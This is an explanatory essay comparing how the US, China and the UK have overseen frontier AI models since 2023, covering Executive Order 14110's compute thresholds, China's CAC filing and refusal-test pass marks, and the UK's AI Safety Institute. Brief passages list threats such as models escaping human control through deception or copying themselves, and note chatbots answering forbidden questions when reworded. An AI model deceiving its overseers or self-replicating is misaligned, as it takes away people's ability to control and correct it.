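# US reporting, Chinese filing and UK voluntary testing of frontier AI models since 2023

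## What the three governments set up in 2023, and what leverage means

In the second half of 2023, the United States, China and the United Kingdom each set up a way to oversee the most capable AI models. The US government ordered developers to report on their models. The Chinese government required companies to complete a security assessment and an official filing before opening an AI service to the public. The British government asked companies to let its specialists test their models, but passed no new law.

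OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had pushed AI up the political agenda, but officials knew little about what the companies were building. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) writes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that most of what governments know about these systems is still what private companies have chosen to disclose. All three designs could give officials more information. They differed far more in what an official could do after learning something alarming, and so in whether a government could change what a developer did with a model.

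### Models, compute, weights and access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI in much the same way. Which models qualify changes over time. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far less capable than the leading models of December 2026.

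Developers train a model by using software to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on its training data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It is a rough guide to capability, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can test the model yet.

Who holds the weights also determines who controls a model after its release. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can still restrict or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run a copy, and the developer cannot recall those copies. A government that wants such a model changed has to act before the developer releases the weights.

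Pre-release access means that outside testers can use a model before the developer offers it to customers or the public. This can range from a few days of typing questions into a nearly finished product to weeks of work on a version without its safeguards. The problems testers can find and the time the developer has to fix them depend on the access the developer grants.

### From June to November 2023

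The UK moved first, with a promise from AI companies. On 12 June, then prime minister Rishi Sunak announced in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK "early or priority access" to models for research and safety. He also pointed to £100 million for a government taskforce to do this work. Engadget's *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government* noted that it was unclear what the companies would share, and that the pledge did not necessarily mean complete access to the models and their code.

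China then became the first of the three governments to issue binding rules. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) are dated 10 July and took effect on 15 August. Seven central government bodies issued them jointly, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that runs the filing system.

On 30 October President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a set of instructions to federal agencies that contained the reporting duty in section 4.2. Two days later the UK opened an international summit at Bletchley Park, to which Sunak had invited China against some domestic advice. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China, and the European Union described the risks of frontier AI, such as serious misuse and loss of control, and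 accepted that their approaches to those risks "may differ".

A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* statement (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as participants, but not China. The Chinese government had therefore endorsed a shared account of the dangers but no part of the testing plan. In his closing *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen the UK's access to their models. The same day he launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which took over from the taskforce.

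### How each design worked

The US order rested on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing or planning to develop what the order called dual-use foundation models. These were large general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks with serious security risks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Companies had to report their current and planned training, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming, which is structured testing for flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The interim threshold for models was 10²⁶ training operations, which no existing model had reached a year later, according to *AI Model Registries* (2024). Section 4.2 of the order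 did not require officials to approve models.

China's Interim Measures apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt firms and universities that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm, which in practice the CAC requires before launch. Much of the text concerns content. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out material that incites subversion or separatism. They also have duties on discrimination, intellectual property and personal data, and must explain their training data and algorithms to officials during inspections.

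Sunak explained the British approach in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), a week before the summit. He argued that companies should not mark their own homework and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, but he saw no sense in writing laws for a technology that nobody fully understood. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) that followed had scientists and computing power but no power to compel companies. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that AISI is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for release decisions and does not certify any system as safe. Its early tests were to cover dangerous uses such as cyberattacks and weapons, harms to society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and signs that people could lose control of it.

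| | US order | China's Interim Measures | UK voluntary testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Developers of models above the threshold, and owners of very large computing clusters | Providers of public AI services that could sway opinion or mobilise people | Nobody; companies take part by choice |
| When | From the planning of a training run onwards | Before public launch, with updates when the filed details change | Before and after release, by arrangement |
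| What the government may do with the result | Study it and prepare other action | Inspect, order corrections, suspend the service | Share findings with the developer, other governments and the public |

### If the developer refuses

The simplest way to tell these tools apart is to ask what happens when a developer will not cooperate.

A developer that fails to send a required report breaks the law but can still train and release the model. Section 4.2 of the US order set no penalty, so any punishment would have had to come from other law.

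A provider that refuses to file in China risks having its public service suspended. Where other laws do not already fix a penalty, officials can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or set a deadline for correction. If the provider still refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The company keeps the model and may go on using it internally. The CAC can have other agencies take technical measures against services that reach China from abroad.

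A company that refuses voluntary testing faces no legal consequence. It releases its model on schedule, and the government knows less about the model. Ministers may complain in public or threaten to legislate.

A licence is stricter than any of these, because the activity is unlawful until the government permits it, and the government may refuse even a developer who answers every question. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 policy paper, compares licences for releasing a model with the approval of medicines. It also considers licences for development, because a company could use a model internally, or a thief could steal it, before its release. But it recommends licensing only for the highest-risk activities, and warns that licensing could overburden developers of then-current models. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* objects that a licensing scheme needs a dedicated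 agency and clear criteria or test standards, which would take months if not years to establish.

None of the three designs was formally a licence. China's filing requirement comes closest, although the Interim Measures deal with permits in a separate article. If a public service cannot lawfully open without a filing, and the CAC can hold back the filing of a provider that has completed every form, then filing works as a licence for public services in practice.

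A disclosure requirement can also let a government stop a model if access to the market depends on disclosure. In July 2023, Hadfield, with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, proposed that developers enter their frontier models in a confidential national registry. Developers would not have to meet a safety standard or run any particular test. But commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could halt a dangerous model by suspending its registration. The US order required disclosure but did not make market access depend on it.

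### What counts as leverage

Leverage is a government's ability to make a developer do something about a model that it would not otherwise have done. This can be a small change, such as an extra safeguard, a week's delay or a narrower release. Leverage is hard to prove because it depends on what the developer would have done anyway. For example, a company that postpones a launch after a government test may already have planned to postpone it.

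Legal authority is a poor guide to a government's leverage. In September 2023 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, though she had no power to compel them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023) records that they published within weeks, and the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) names seven that did, including Amazon and OpenAI. The government therefore had some leverage without legal authority, but how much is unclear. The department acknowledged that some companies were already following some of the practices it recommended, so the request may have affected what they published more than how they worked.

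Conversely, a legal duty can change little. Until the US standards agency issued guidance on red-teaming, the order required companies to report the results of tests they had already run for certain dangers. This gave officials information but did not require companies to run any more tests.

Leverage is also different from using power wisely. A regulator who makes a chatbot refuse questions about a politically awkward event has exercised leverage, whether or not anyone is safer as a result. A developer that holds back a dangerous model out of its own caution may have done more good, but not because of government leverage.

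### Five questions about leverage

The three systems differ in what the government learns and how early. *Frontier AI Regulation* treats information as a precondition for everything else a regulator does, because officials who do not understand an industry will regulate the wrong things. The US order required the earliest disclosure, covering training runs that companies were still planning. A Chinese filing concerns a service that is nearly ready for the public. British testers could observe a model's behaviour directly, but only if its developer gave them access.

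The second question is whether the government can judge what it learns, since test results are of little use to an official who cannot tell whether the tests were any good. When AISI opened, most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Having its own testers helps a government, up to a point. The British government acknowledged at the outset that evaluations might miss the limits of a model's abilities. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues still report an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

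On paper, the three designs differ most in whether the government can force a change or stop a release. China has a power of suspension, while section 4.2 provides no comparable power and AISI has none. A government without such a power can still use persuasion, publicity and the threat of legislation, and it may hold stronger powers under laws unrelated to AI.

The fourth question is which developers and models the system covers. A government may have strong leverage over domestic companies but none over a foreign developer whose open-weight model its citizens can download. Developers also keep some models for internal use. China's Interim Measures exempt these models, whereas the US reporting duty began with training and so did not depend on a public launch.

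Finally, leverage depends on whether the power lasts. A company can withdraw voluntary access if it changes its mind, and a new president can revoke an executive order, as Donald Trump did with Biden's on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

A government that does badly on one of these questions can lose the benefit of doing well on the others. For example, the power to suspend a service does little about a danger the regulator never tests for, and giving expert testers early access achieves little if the developer can ignore their findings.

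## The case for compulsory reporting: the US order

Supporters of the US order valued its reporting duty because it was mandatory and applied before training began. Critics replied that Congress had never given the president the power to demand such reports.

### Who had to report, and what

The Biden Administration gave the Commerce Department until 28 January 2024 to impose two reporting duties. One applied to companies that were developing a "potential" dual-use foundation model or had shown that they intended to. The other applied to any individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster.

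The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns from raw data without human labels. The model also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (here, another word for weights) and be able to serve a wide range of purposes. Finally, it had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make or use weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model with safeguards still met the definition, so a company could not avoid reporting by training its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests.

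Developers had to keep the government informed about:

- their current and planned training runs, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated physical and digital attacks
- who owned and who possessed each model's weights, and how they guarded them
- how each model performed in red-team tests, and what the developer had done to improve the results or make the model more secure

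Ownership and possession can differ, for example when a developer's weights are stored on a cloud company's servers. Owners of large clusters had to report only each cluster's existence, location and computing power.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, had until late July 2024 to write guidance on red-teaming. Until the guidance existed, developers had to report any tests they had run on whether a model could make biological weapons easier for non-state groups to develop or use, find and exploit software flaws, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy or spread itself. After that, they had to report results from tests based on the guidance. The law firm Covington read the order as requiring the tests themselves, but the text mentions only their results. Covington also noted that the order told companies to report to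 "the Federal Government" without naming an office.

### The thresholds

The order also set thresholds based on computing power, which applied until the Commerce Department set its own:

- for most models, more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations in training
- for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10²³ operations
- for clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, from machines in a single data centre linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second

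The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a much smaller model could help someone design a pathogen.

The order's wording was unclear in two places. The threshold covered any model that "was trained" with that much computing power, although the reporting duty also covered planned training. The sensible reading is that a company planning a run above the threshold had to report the plan. It was also unclear whether a model above the threshold had to meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model as well. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's note to its clients, suggests that any model above a threshold automatically counted as one. That reading suits large chatbots better than a model trained mainly on gene sequences, which hardly serves the wide range of purposes in the definition.

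According to an account repeated by Morrison Foerster, a Biden official told a briefing that the general threshold was not expected to cover existing models but would probably cover the next generation. The largest version of GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, took 3.14 × 10²³ operations to train, about 1/318 of the threshold. The mandate applied only to models that were large enough, although a White House spokesperson said it would apply to all future commercial AI models in the United States.

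The Commerce Department could change the thresholds after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Covington warned clients that the department could therefore extend the reporting requirement to more models without a new order.

### A worked example

Engineers often estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training data, then by 6. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights.

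Take a model with one trillion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations

At 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the training run is 10% below the threshold of 10²⁶, so the developer has nothing to report. If the developer trains the same model on 20 trillion tokens, the run takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and the developer must report it. The run reaches the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens.

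A cluster at the threshold can in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second, but its chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% utilisation it performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

| Training run | Operations | Time on a threshold cluster at 40% utilisation | Above its threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
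| Biological model at its threshold | 10²³ | 42 minutes | At the line |
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 2.2 hours | No |
| One trillion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10²⁵ | 26 days | No |
| General model at the threshold | 10²⁶ | 29 days | At the line |
| One trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 35 days | Yes |

Morrison Foerster estimated that such a cluster would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the leading chips for AI training. That estimate uses the peak speed on Nvidia's data sheet, which assumes the chip can skip half of the arithmetic. Large training runs seldom use that shortcut, and without it the cluster would need about 100,000 chips.

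The two duties could apply to different organisations. A developer with a cluster half the size of the reporting threshold could still train a model large enough to report, in about 58 days instead of the 29 needed with a cluster at the threshold. It would have to report the model but not the cluster. A company that rented out a cluster above the threshold but never trained a model would have to report only the cluster.

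A developer in this example could stay just under the threshold by training the one-trillion-parameter model on 16 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion. It could also build a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, since the estimate counts only those in use. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion at a time, it would not reach the threshold until about 167 trillion tokens. Morrison Foerster expected some companies to aim just below the thresholds, as Nvidia had done when it designed chips to fall below US export limits. The order allowed officials to revise the thresholds in response, but this works only if they keep up with changes in how models are built.

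### What the order did not contain

Section 4.2 required no approval or waiting period and gave the government no power to block a release. A company could report a planned training run and start it the same day. If tests showed that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, the company had to report the result and any countermeasures it had taken, but the section did not require it to take any.

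Section 4.2 required information "on an ongoing basis", but not every day, and did not provide for government-run tests or require developers to seek permission. Opponents sometimes described a much stronger rule. At a March 2024 hearing, printed as the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that developers would have to submit to government-run red-teaming, and spoke of innovators having to seek permission. The subcommittee's Republican chair, Nancy Mace, said that firms would have to share their secrets daily.

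The Defense Production Act gave the reporting duty some force. The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* sets a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both for anyone who wilfully fails to provide information that the Act requires. The president can also ask a court to order compliance. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford 50,000 advanced chips, but a court order or a prison sentence is not. The penalties did not depend on how dangerous the model was, and a developer that accurately reported an alarming result had done all that section 4.2 required.

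### The argument for a legal duty

Biden described the order as the biggest step any government had yet taken on AI safety, according to Morrison Foerster. His supporters' best argument for the reporting duty was that companies could not opt out. Several leading US companies had made voluntary commitments on safety and transparency to the White House in July 2023. The order also covered companies that had made none, and it required every developer to disclose the same things. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told the House Oversight Committee that critics were confusing the order's demand for "accountability" with surveillance.

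Another advantage was that the reporting duty began early. The order's policy section called for ways to understand and reduce the risks of AI systems "before they are put to use". On the figures above, a reportable run would keep a threshold-sized cluster busy for about a month, and the duty started before that, at the planning stage. Officials could therefore ask about a developer's security while there was still time to improve it, which matters because better security cannot recover stolen weights.

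The order also applied where most frontier developers were. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to disclose information about future large models. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technology, opposed the order but testified that the United States led the world in supplying AI capabilities. Developers might take their technology elsewhere to avoid reporting, as Mace feared, but a duty to report seems a weak reason to move a frontier laboratory abroad, especially when it does not limit what the laboratory may build.

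Supporters also saw reporting as a first step. Turner Lee called the administration's work "preparation toward a more responsible, inclusive AI ecosystem" and urged Congress to legislate. Other parts of the order also prepared for further regulation. The Department of Energy had to develop tools to evaluate whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. The Department of Homeland Security had to recommend ways to oversee the training, release and use of models that might help people make such weapons, including mandatory safety evaluations. In 2024 the Commerce Department drafted a permanent reporting rule. If Congress later wanted a licensing system, officials would already know which companies it would cover and what their tests could measure.

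Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued against the order before the committee. He said governments had used such information before to intimidate people into doing things against their will, without due process. If he was right, reporting gave officials more leverage than the text of section 4.2 suggests, because a company that knows the government has read its test results may be less willing to ignore them. This leverage is less accountable than an open power to block a release, because it is hard to see from outside and gives a company no formal decision to appeal against.

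Collecting the information also carried a security risk. Mace cited a warning by John Villasenor of Brookings that a government record of the country's largest AI facilities could become a target list for foreign spies and hackers. She added that hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account the year before. Under the Act, officials may not publish information that companies give in confidence unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence, and an official who wilfully breaks this rule can go to prison. This deters leaks by officials but does not stop foreign intelligence services from stealing the information. The risk was greatest for details of how companies protected their model weights, which were also among the most useful information for the government.

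### Does the Defense Production Act reach this far?

An executive order can bind private companies only if the Constitution or Congress gives the president the power to issue it. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for the reporting duties. The White House's letter to Congress, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), shows that he used a different law, on emergency economic powers, for the later subsections on foreign customers of US cloud firms.

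Republicans attacked the order's legal basis within weeks. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden inconsistent for using the Act on AI developers but not to speed up environmental permits for chip factories. In late January 2024, days before the order's first major deadlines, AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) described technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists working together against it. The next month, the attorneys general of 20 states wrote to the Commerce Secretary, arguing that the Act lets the government encourage production but not regulate a new technology.

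Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and most of it concerns production. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets the president require companies to fulfil defence contracts before other orders, and Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand supply. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers.

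The order did not specify which part of the Act it was using. Covington thought the best fit was section 705, in Title VII, which lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. In 2003 Congress amended the section to state that this authority includes gathering information for studies of how well US industry can support national defence. The strongest argument for section 4.2 relies on this industrial survey power.

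Two of the objections that Chilson raised at the hearing do not apply to Section 705. He argued that the United States had no shortage of AI and that reporting would not produce more of it. Those points would matter if Biden had used Title I, which requires a finding that a material is scarce before the president can control its distribution in the civilian market. Section 705 has no such condition, and a survey is meant to let the government find out what industry can do and where it is vulnerable, not to increase production.

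Chilson's remaining objection was that the president had acted before Congress, which was then considering 28 AI bills. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that the president had to act because none of those bills had become law and Congress was not doing its job. This is a good political answer, but it is legally weak because a president does not gain statutory powers when Congress is slow. The better reply is that Congress had granted the survey power 20 years earlier. Whether that power covered AI developers depends on the wording of section 705.

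Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, makes the more careful case against the order. Mehra accepts that section 705 is a plausible basis for the reporting duty and that its broad language seems to give the president wide discretion. But the information has to serve the Act's purposes, which Mehra takes to be securing the supply of goods and services for national defence. Past presidents used the Act for things like military contracts, the Trans-Alaska pipeline and Covid vaccines. In Mehra's view, Biden used it against speculative and general harms from AI, such as bias and job losses.

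Much of this evidence comes from the wrong part of the order. Mehra quotes passages about discrimination, lost jobs and labelling AI content from the introduction and the general principles, but the stated purpose of section 4.2 is to ensure the availability of safe and reliable AI, including for national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, which it defines to include "cyber" systems. Most of the historical examples are of presidents using the Act to obtain or expand supplies, so they provide little evidence about the limits of a power to ask questions.

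Mehra also raises the major questions doctrine, under which US courts hesitate to read vague statutes as granting powers of great economic or political significance. Mehra suggests, without giving cost figures, that compliance might be expensive and delay products. This objection seems weak because no model had reached the general reporting threshold a year after the order.

The critics had a stronger argument about scope. A study normally has a defined subject and an end, and section 705 requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they begin, but section 4.2 required reports indefinitely. The location of large clusters, the plans of leading developers and the security of their weights fit an industrial survey well, because they all bear on what US industry could provide in a crisis. Test results on whether a chatbot helps terrorists fit less well, because they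 concern what customers might do with a product. Chilson's objection that the order offered no limiting principle also has some merit. If "industrial base" covers any technology that might one day matter for defence, a president could demand regular reports from almost any advanced industry.

No court ruled on these questions before Trump revoked the order. The two sides may have been closer than the hearing suggested. Mehra thinks judges would probably uphold an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, if it were clearly linked to specific defence needs. That would preserve the part of section 4.2 on protecting weights, and perhaps more. A narrower order might have kept most of the information but lost some of the test results, which officials most needed to judge how dangerous a model was.

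Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically, although Mace complained that the new powers had no logical end date. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed 30 September as the next expiry date. In October, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, the Trump administration was turning to the Act again, this time to raise fuel production. The survey power lasts longer than the rest because section 705 allows the president to collect information for two years after the Act lapses.

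Biden's use of the Defense Production Act may have strengthened the government's legal position in a later dispute with Anthropic. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act to make the company supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, thought that Hegseth probably meant the far stronger powers of Title I. Biden's reporting duty did not settle whether those powers covered such a demand. But Rozenshtein argued that because Biden had already applied the Act to AI developers, Anthropic would find it harder to claim that the Act did not cover AI at all.

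## The case for filing before launch: China's Interim Measures

An alarming test result can hold up a release in China, unlike under the US order. The provider of a public chatbot has to let officials try the model first, and in practice it cannot open the service until the CAC accepts its filing. Officials built most of this procedure after the Interim Measures were issued and did not publish full rules, so outsiders know about it largely from lawyers, company staff and technical standards.

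### Article 17 and the April draft

Article 17, a single sentence, sets out the duty to assess and file for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Providers must file under rules that the CAC had written for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts or videos a user sees. Those rules, in force since March 2022, required a company to submit its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a few other details within ten working days after launch. Read literally, Article 17 allows a company to file once its service is running. It does not mention government tests, and it sets neither criteria for refusing a filing nor a deadline for officials to decide.

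The CAC had first proposed stricter rules. *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) explains that the draft of 11 April 2023 covered more than public services. The draft also gave providers three months to retrain a model after discovering unlawful content. It required truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity in all training data and outputs, a standard that *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) calls effectively impossible to meet.

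Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposals for softening the draft. Baidu, which had released an invitation-only version of its chatbot Ernie Bot a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar changes. Their timing was good because the economy was weak and ChatGPT had just shown that Chinese developers were behind. In the final text, released in July, the central government limited the rules to public services, dropped the three-month deadline and asked providers only for "effective measures" to improve their data, but it kept the duty to assess and file. Neither Alibaba nor Baidu had opened its generative AI tools to the general public by then, and experts believed both had been waiting for the final rules, according to Fortune (2023).

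Besides having its service suspended, a provider can be penalized under laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and serious cases can lead to police sanctions or criminal prosecution. The Interim Measures also make a provider legally responsible as the producer of whatever its model generates. Zou and Zhang note that no earlier Chinese regulation had treated AI companies this way. A provider therefore has a reason to keep correcting its model after the CAC accepts the filing.

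### Two filings

For generative AI, the CAC kept the old algorithm filing and added a second, much harder one. The fullest account of how they work is by Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, read official documents and Chinese legal commentary, and between April and June 2024 interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. For a typical public chatbot, it runs as follows:

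1. The company files its algorithm under the older system, which is largely a formality.
2. It prepares the second filing, which lawyers call the large-model filing. The attachments include a security self-assessment report, a service agreement, the rules for staff who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It creates test accounts so that the provincial branch of the CAC can use the model before launch.
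4. Officials, or outside agencies working for them, test the model. If they are dissatisfied, the company retunes it and they test it again.
5. Once the CAC is satisfied, the provincial branch publishes the filing and the central CAC adds it to a national list.

The lawyers disagreed about whether companies start the second filing themselves or wait for the CAC to ask, and about whether provincial officials run their own tests or only forward documents to Beijing. One lawyer explained that practice had come first and that formal rules might follow.

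In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 registry records and estimated that a new model usually waits two to five months. Beijing city officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average to two months, partly by giving companies one-on-one guidance (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Companies can use some of the wait to prepare for launch, so the real delay may be shorter.

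Applications that call a filed model directly, for example through a programming interface, go through a lighter procedure called registration. If a hospital adds a filed chatbot to its website without changing the model, the local internet office records the application and the central CAC does not have to assess the model again. Qian found that registration still usually took two to three months. Qian's data include both companies that build a model from scratch and companies that fine-tune an open-weight model, meaning that they train it further.

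### The pass marks

The Interim Measures do not define how safe a model has to be. A Chinese technical committee on cybersecurity supplied figures in February 2024 in a document known as TC260-003, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud were among the organisations that drafted it. The document lists 31 risks, mostly concerning content, and tells developers to prepare four sets of material:

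- a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which they should update weekly
- at least 2,000 general test questions covering all 31 risks
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer
- at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and gender

Developers then draw random samples from the questions and from their training data.

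| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, with software | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions for each of three methods | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
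| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The three methods for checking answers are human review, keyword matching and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories). Developers must also reject any source of training data with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content.

The two refusal tests work against each other. A developer could easily pass the first by making its chatbot refuse anything political, but the chatbot would then fail the second.

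TC260-003's successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect as national standard GB/T 45654 on 1 November 2025. It keeps the same pass marks, but only the 90% mark for safe answers remains in the main text. The sample sizes and the other marks in the table are now in an appendix of reference methods, under which developers should also cover every language and medium a service offers. Like TC260-003, the standard calls for a new in-house assessment after important updates.

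*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a Bit Wise explainer based on a 2024 draft of the national standard, points out that the standard is only recommended and not legally binding. Developers also run all these tests themselves. They may hire an outside agency, but industry insiders said that almost none had. Three responsible managers have to sign an in-house report, which makes it riskier to lie. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing nevertheless argued that companies could use forbidden training data and hide it from regulators, and several lawyers said that the rules on the origin of data were hard to enforce.

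The government's own tests therefore matter more than the paperwork. An official with a test account can see what the chatbot answers, but not what is in its training data.

Regulators also often ask for more than the published minimum. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advises developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97% and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions. In a July 2024 report excerpted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, people familiar with the process told The Wall Street Journal that the CAC required 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer.

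Meeting every requirement in TC260-003 does not guarantee acceptance, and a developer that misses one may still be accepted. The developer can report the failure and explain how it will fix the problem. The document has no rules for how regulators should treat such a report, so they have a lot of discretion.

### A model that fails

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot against the published marks. These figures are invented.

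| | Pass mark | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers out of 1,000 | At least 900 | 880 | 940 | 930 |
| Forbidden questions refused out of 300 | At least 285 | 276 | 297 | 291 |
| Permitted questions refused out of 300 | No more than 15 | 6 | 27 | 12 |

The first version gives too many unsafe answers and refuses too few forbidden questions. The company adds keywords to its filter and trains the model to refuse more often. The second version passes both tests but refuses 27 harmless questions, perhaps because the filter blocks any mention of an ethnic minority. The company then trains the model on examples of acceptable answers, and the third version passes every test.

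The company submits its documents and opens the test accounts. Provincial officials ask their own questions and find that the chatbot answers some forbidden questions when they are reworded, so they do not accept the filing. The company retunes the model, repeats its own tests to check that it has not broken anything else, and asks the officials to test it again. In the meantime, it cannot offer the chatbot to the public.

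With a small sample, the result also depends partly on chance. A model that refuses 95% of forbidden questions on average has only about a 57% chance of refusing at least 285 out of a random 300. At a true rate of 97%, the chance rises to about 98%. Developers therefore have good reason to aim above the published threshold even if their provincial regulator does not ask them to.

An anonymous employee of a company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first round of official testing for unclear reasons, and had passed the second only after months of "guessing and adjusting", as NBC Chicago relayed. This example clearly shows leverage, because the company changed its model and waited months to satisfy the government. But it is only one person's account. A company that has to guess what is wrong may also change things that nobody objected to.

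The effect on content is easier to see. Euronews (2024) reported that the regulations had led China's most popular chatbots to decline questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. China's older censorship rules would probably have led developers to block such questions anyway, but the filing let officials check the chatbots' responses before the public saw them.

### Is filing a licence?

Scholars of Chinese AI policy disagree about whether the procedure amounts to licensing. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, wrote that regulators treated it "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process", because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, relying on lawyers' observations, wrote that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local CAC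 offices and did not need a licence before launch.

The Chinese system is fairly similar to the American one if Zhang is right, since a company tells the government about its model and carries on, but if Sheehan is right, officials decide which models the public can use.

Bit Wise's 2024 interviews with lawyers mostly support Sheehan. Bit Wise concluded from them that regulators clearly could test products before launch and keep them offline. This evidence is limited because Bit Wise spoke to only a few lawyers, who sometimes contradicted one another, and Sheehan himself commented on a draft of the article.

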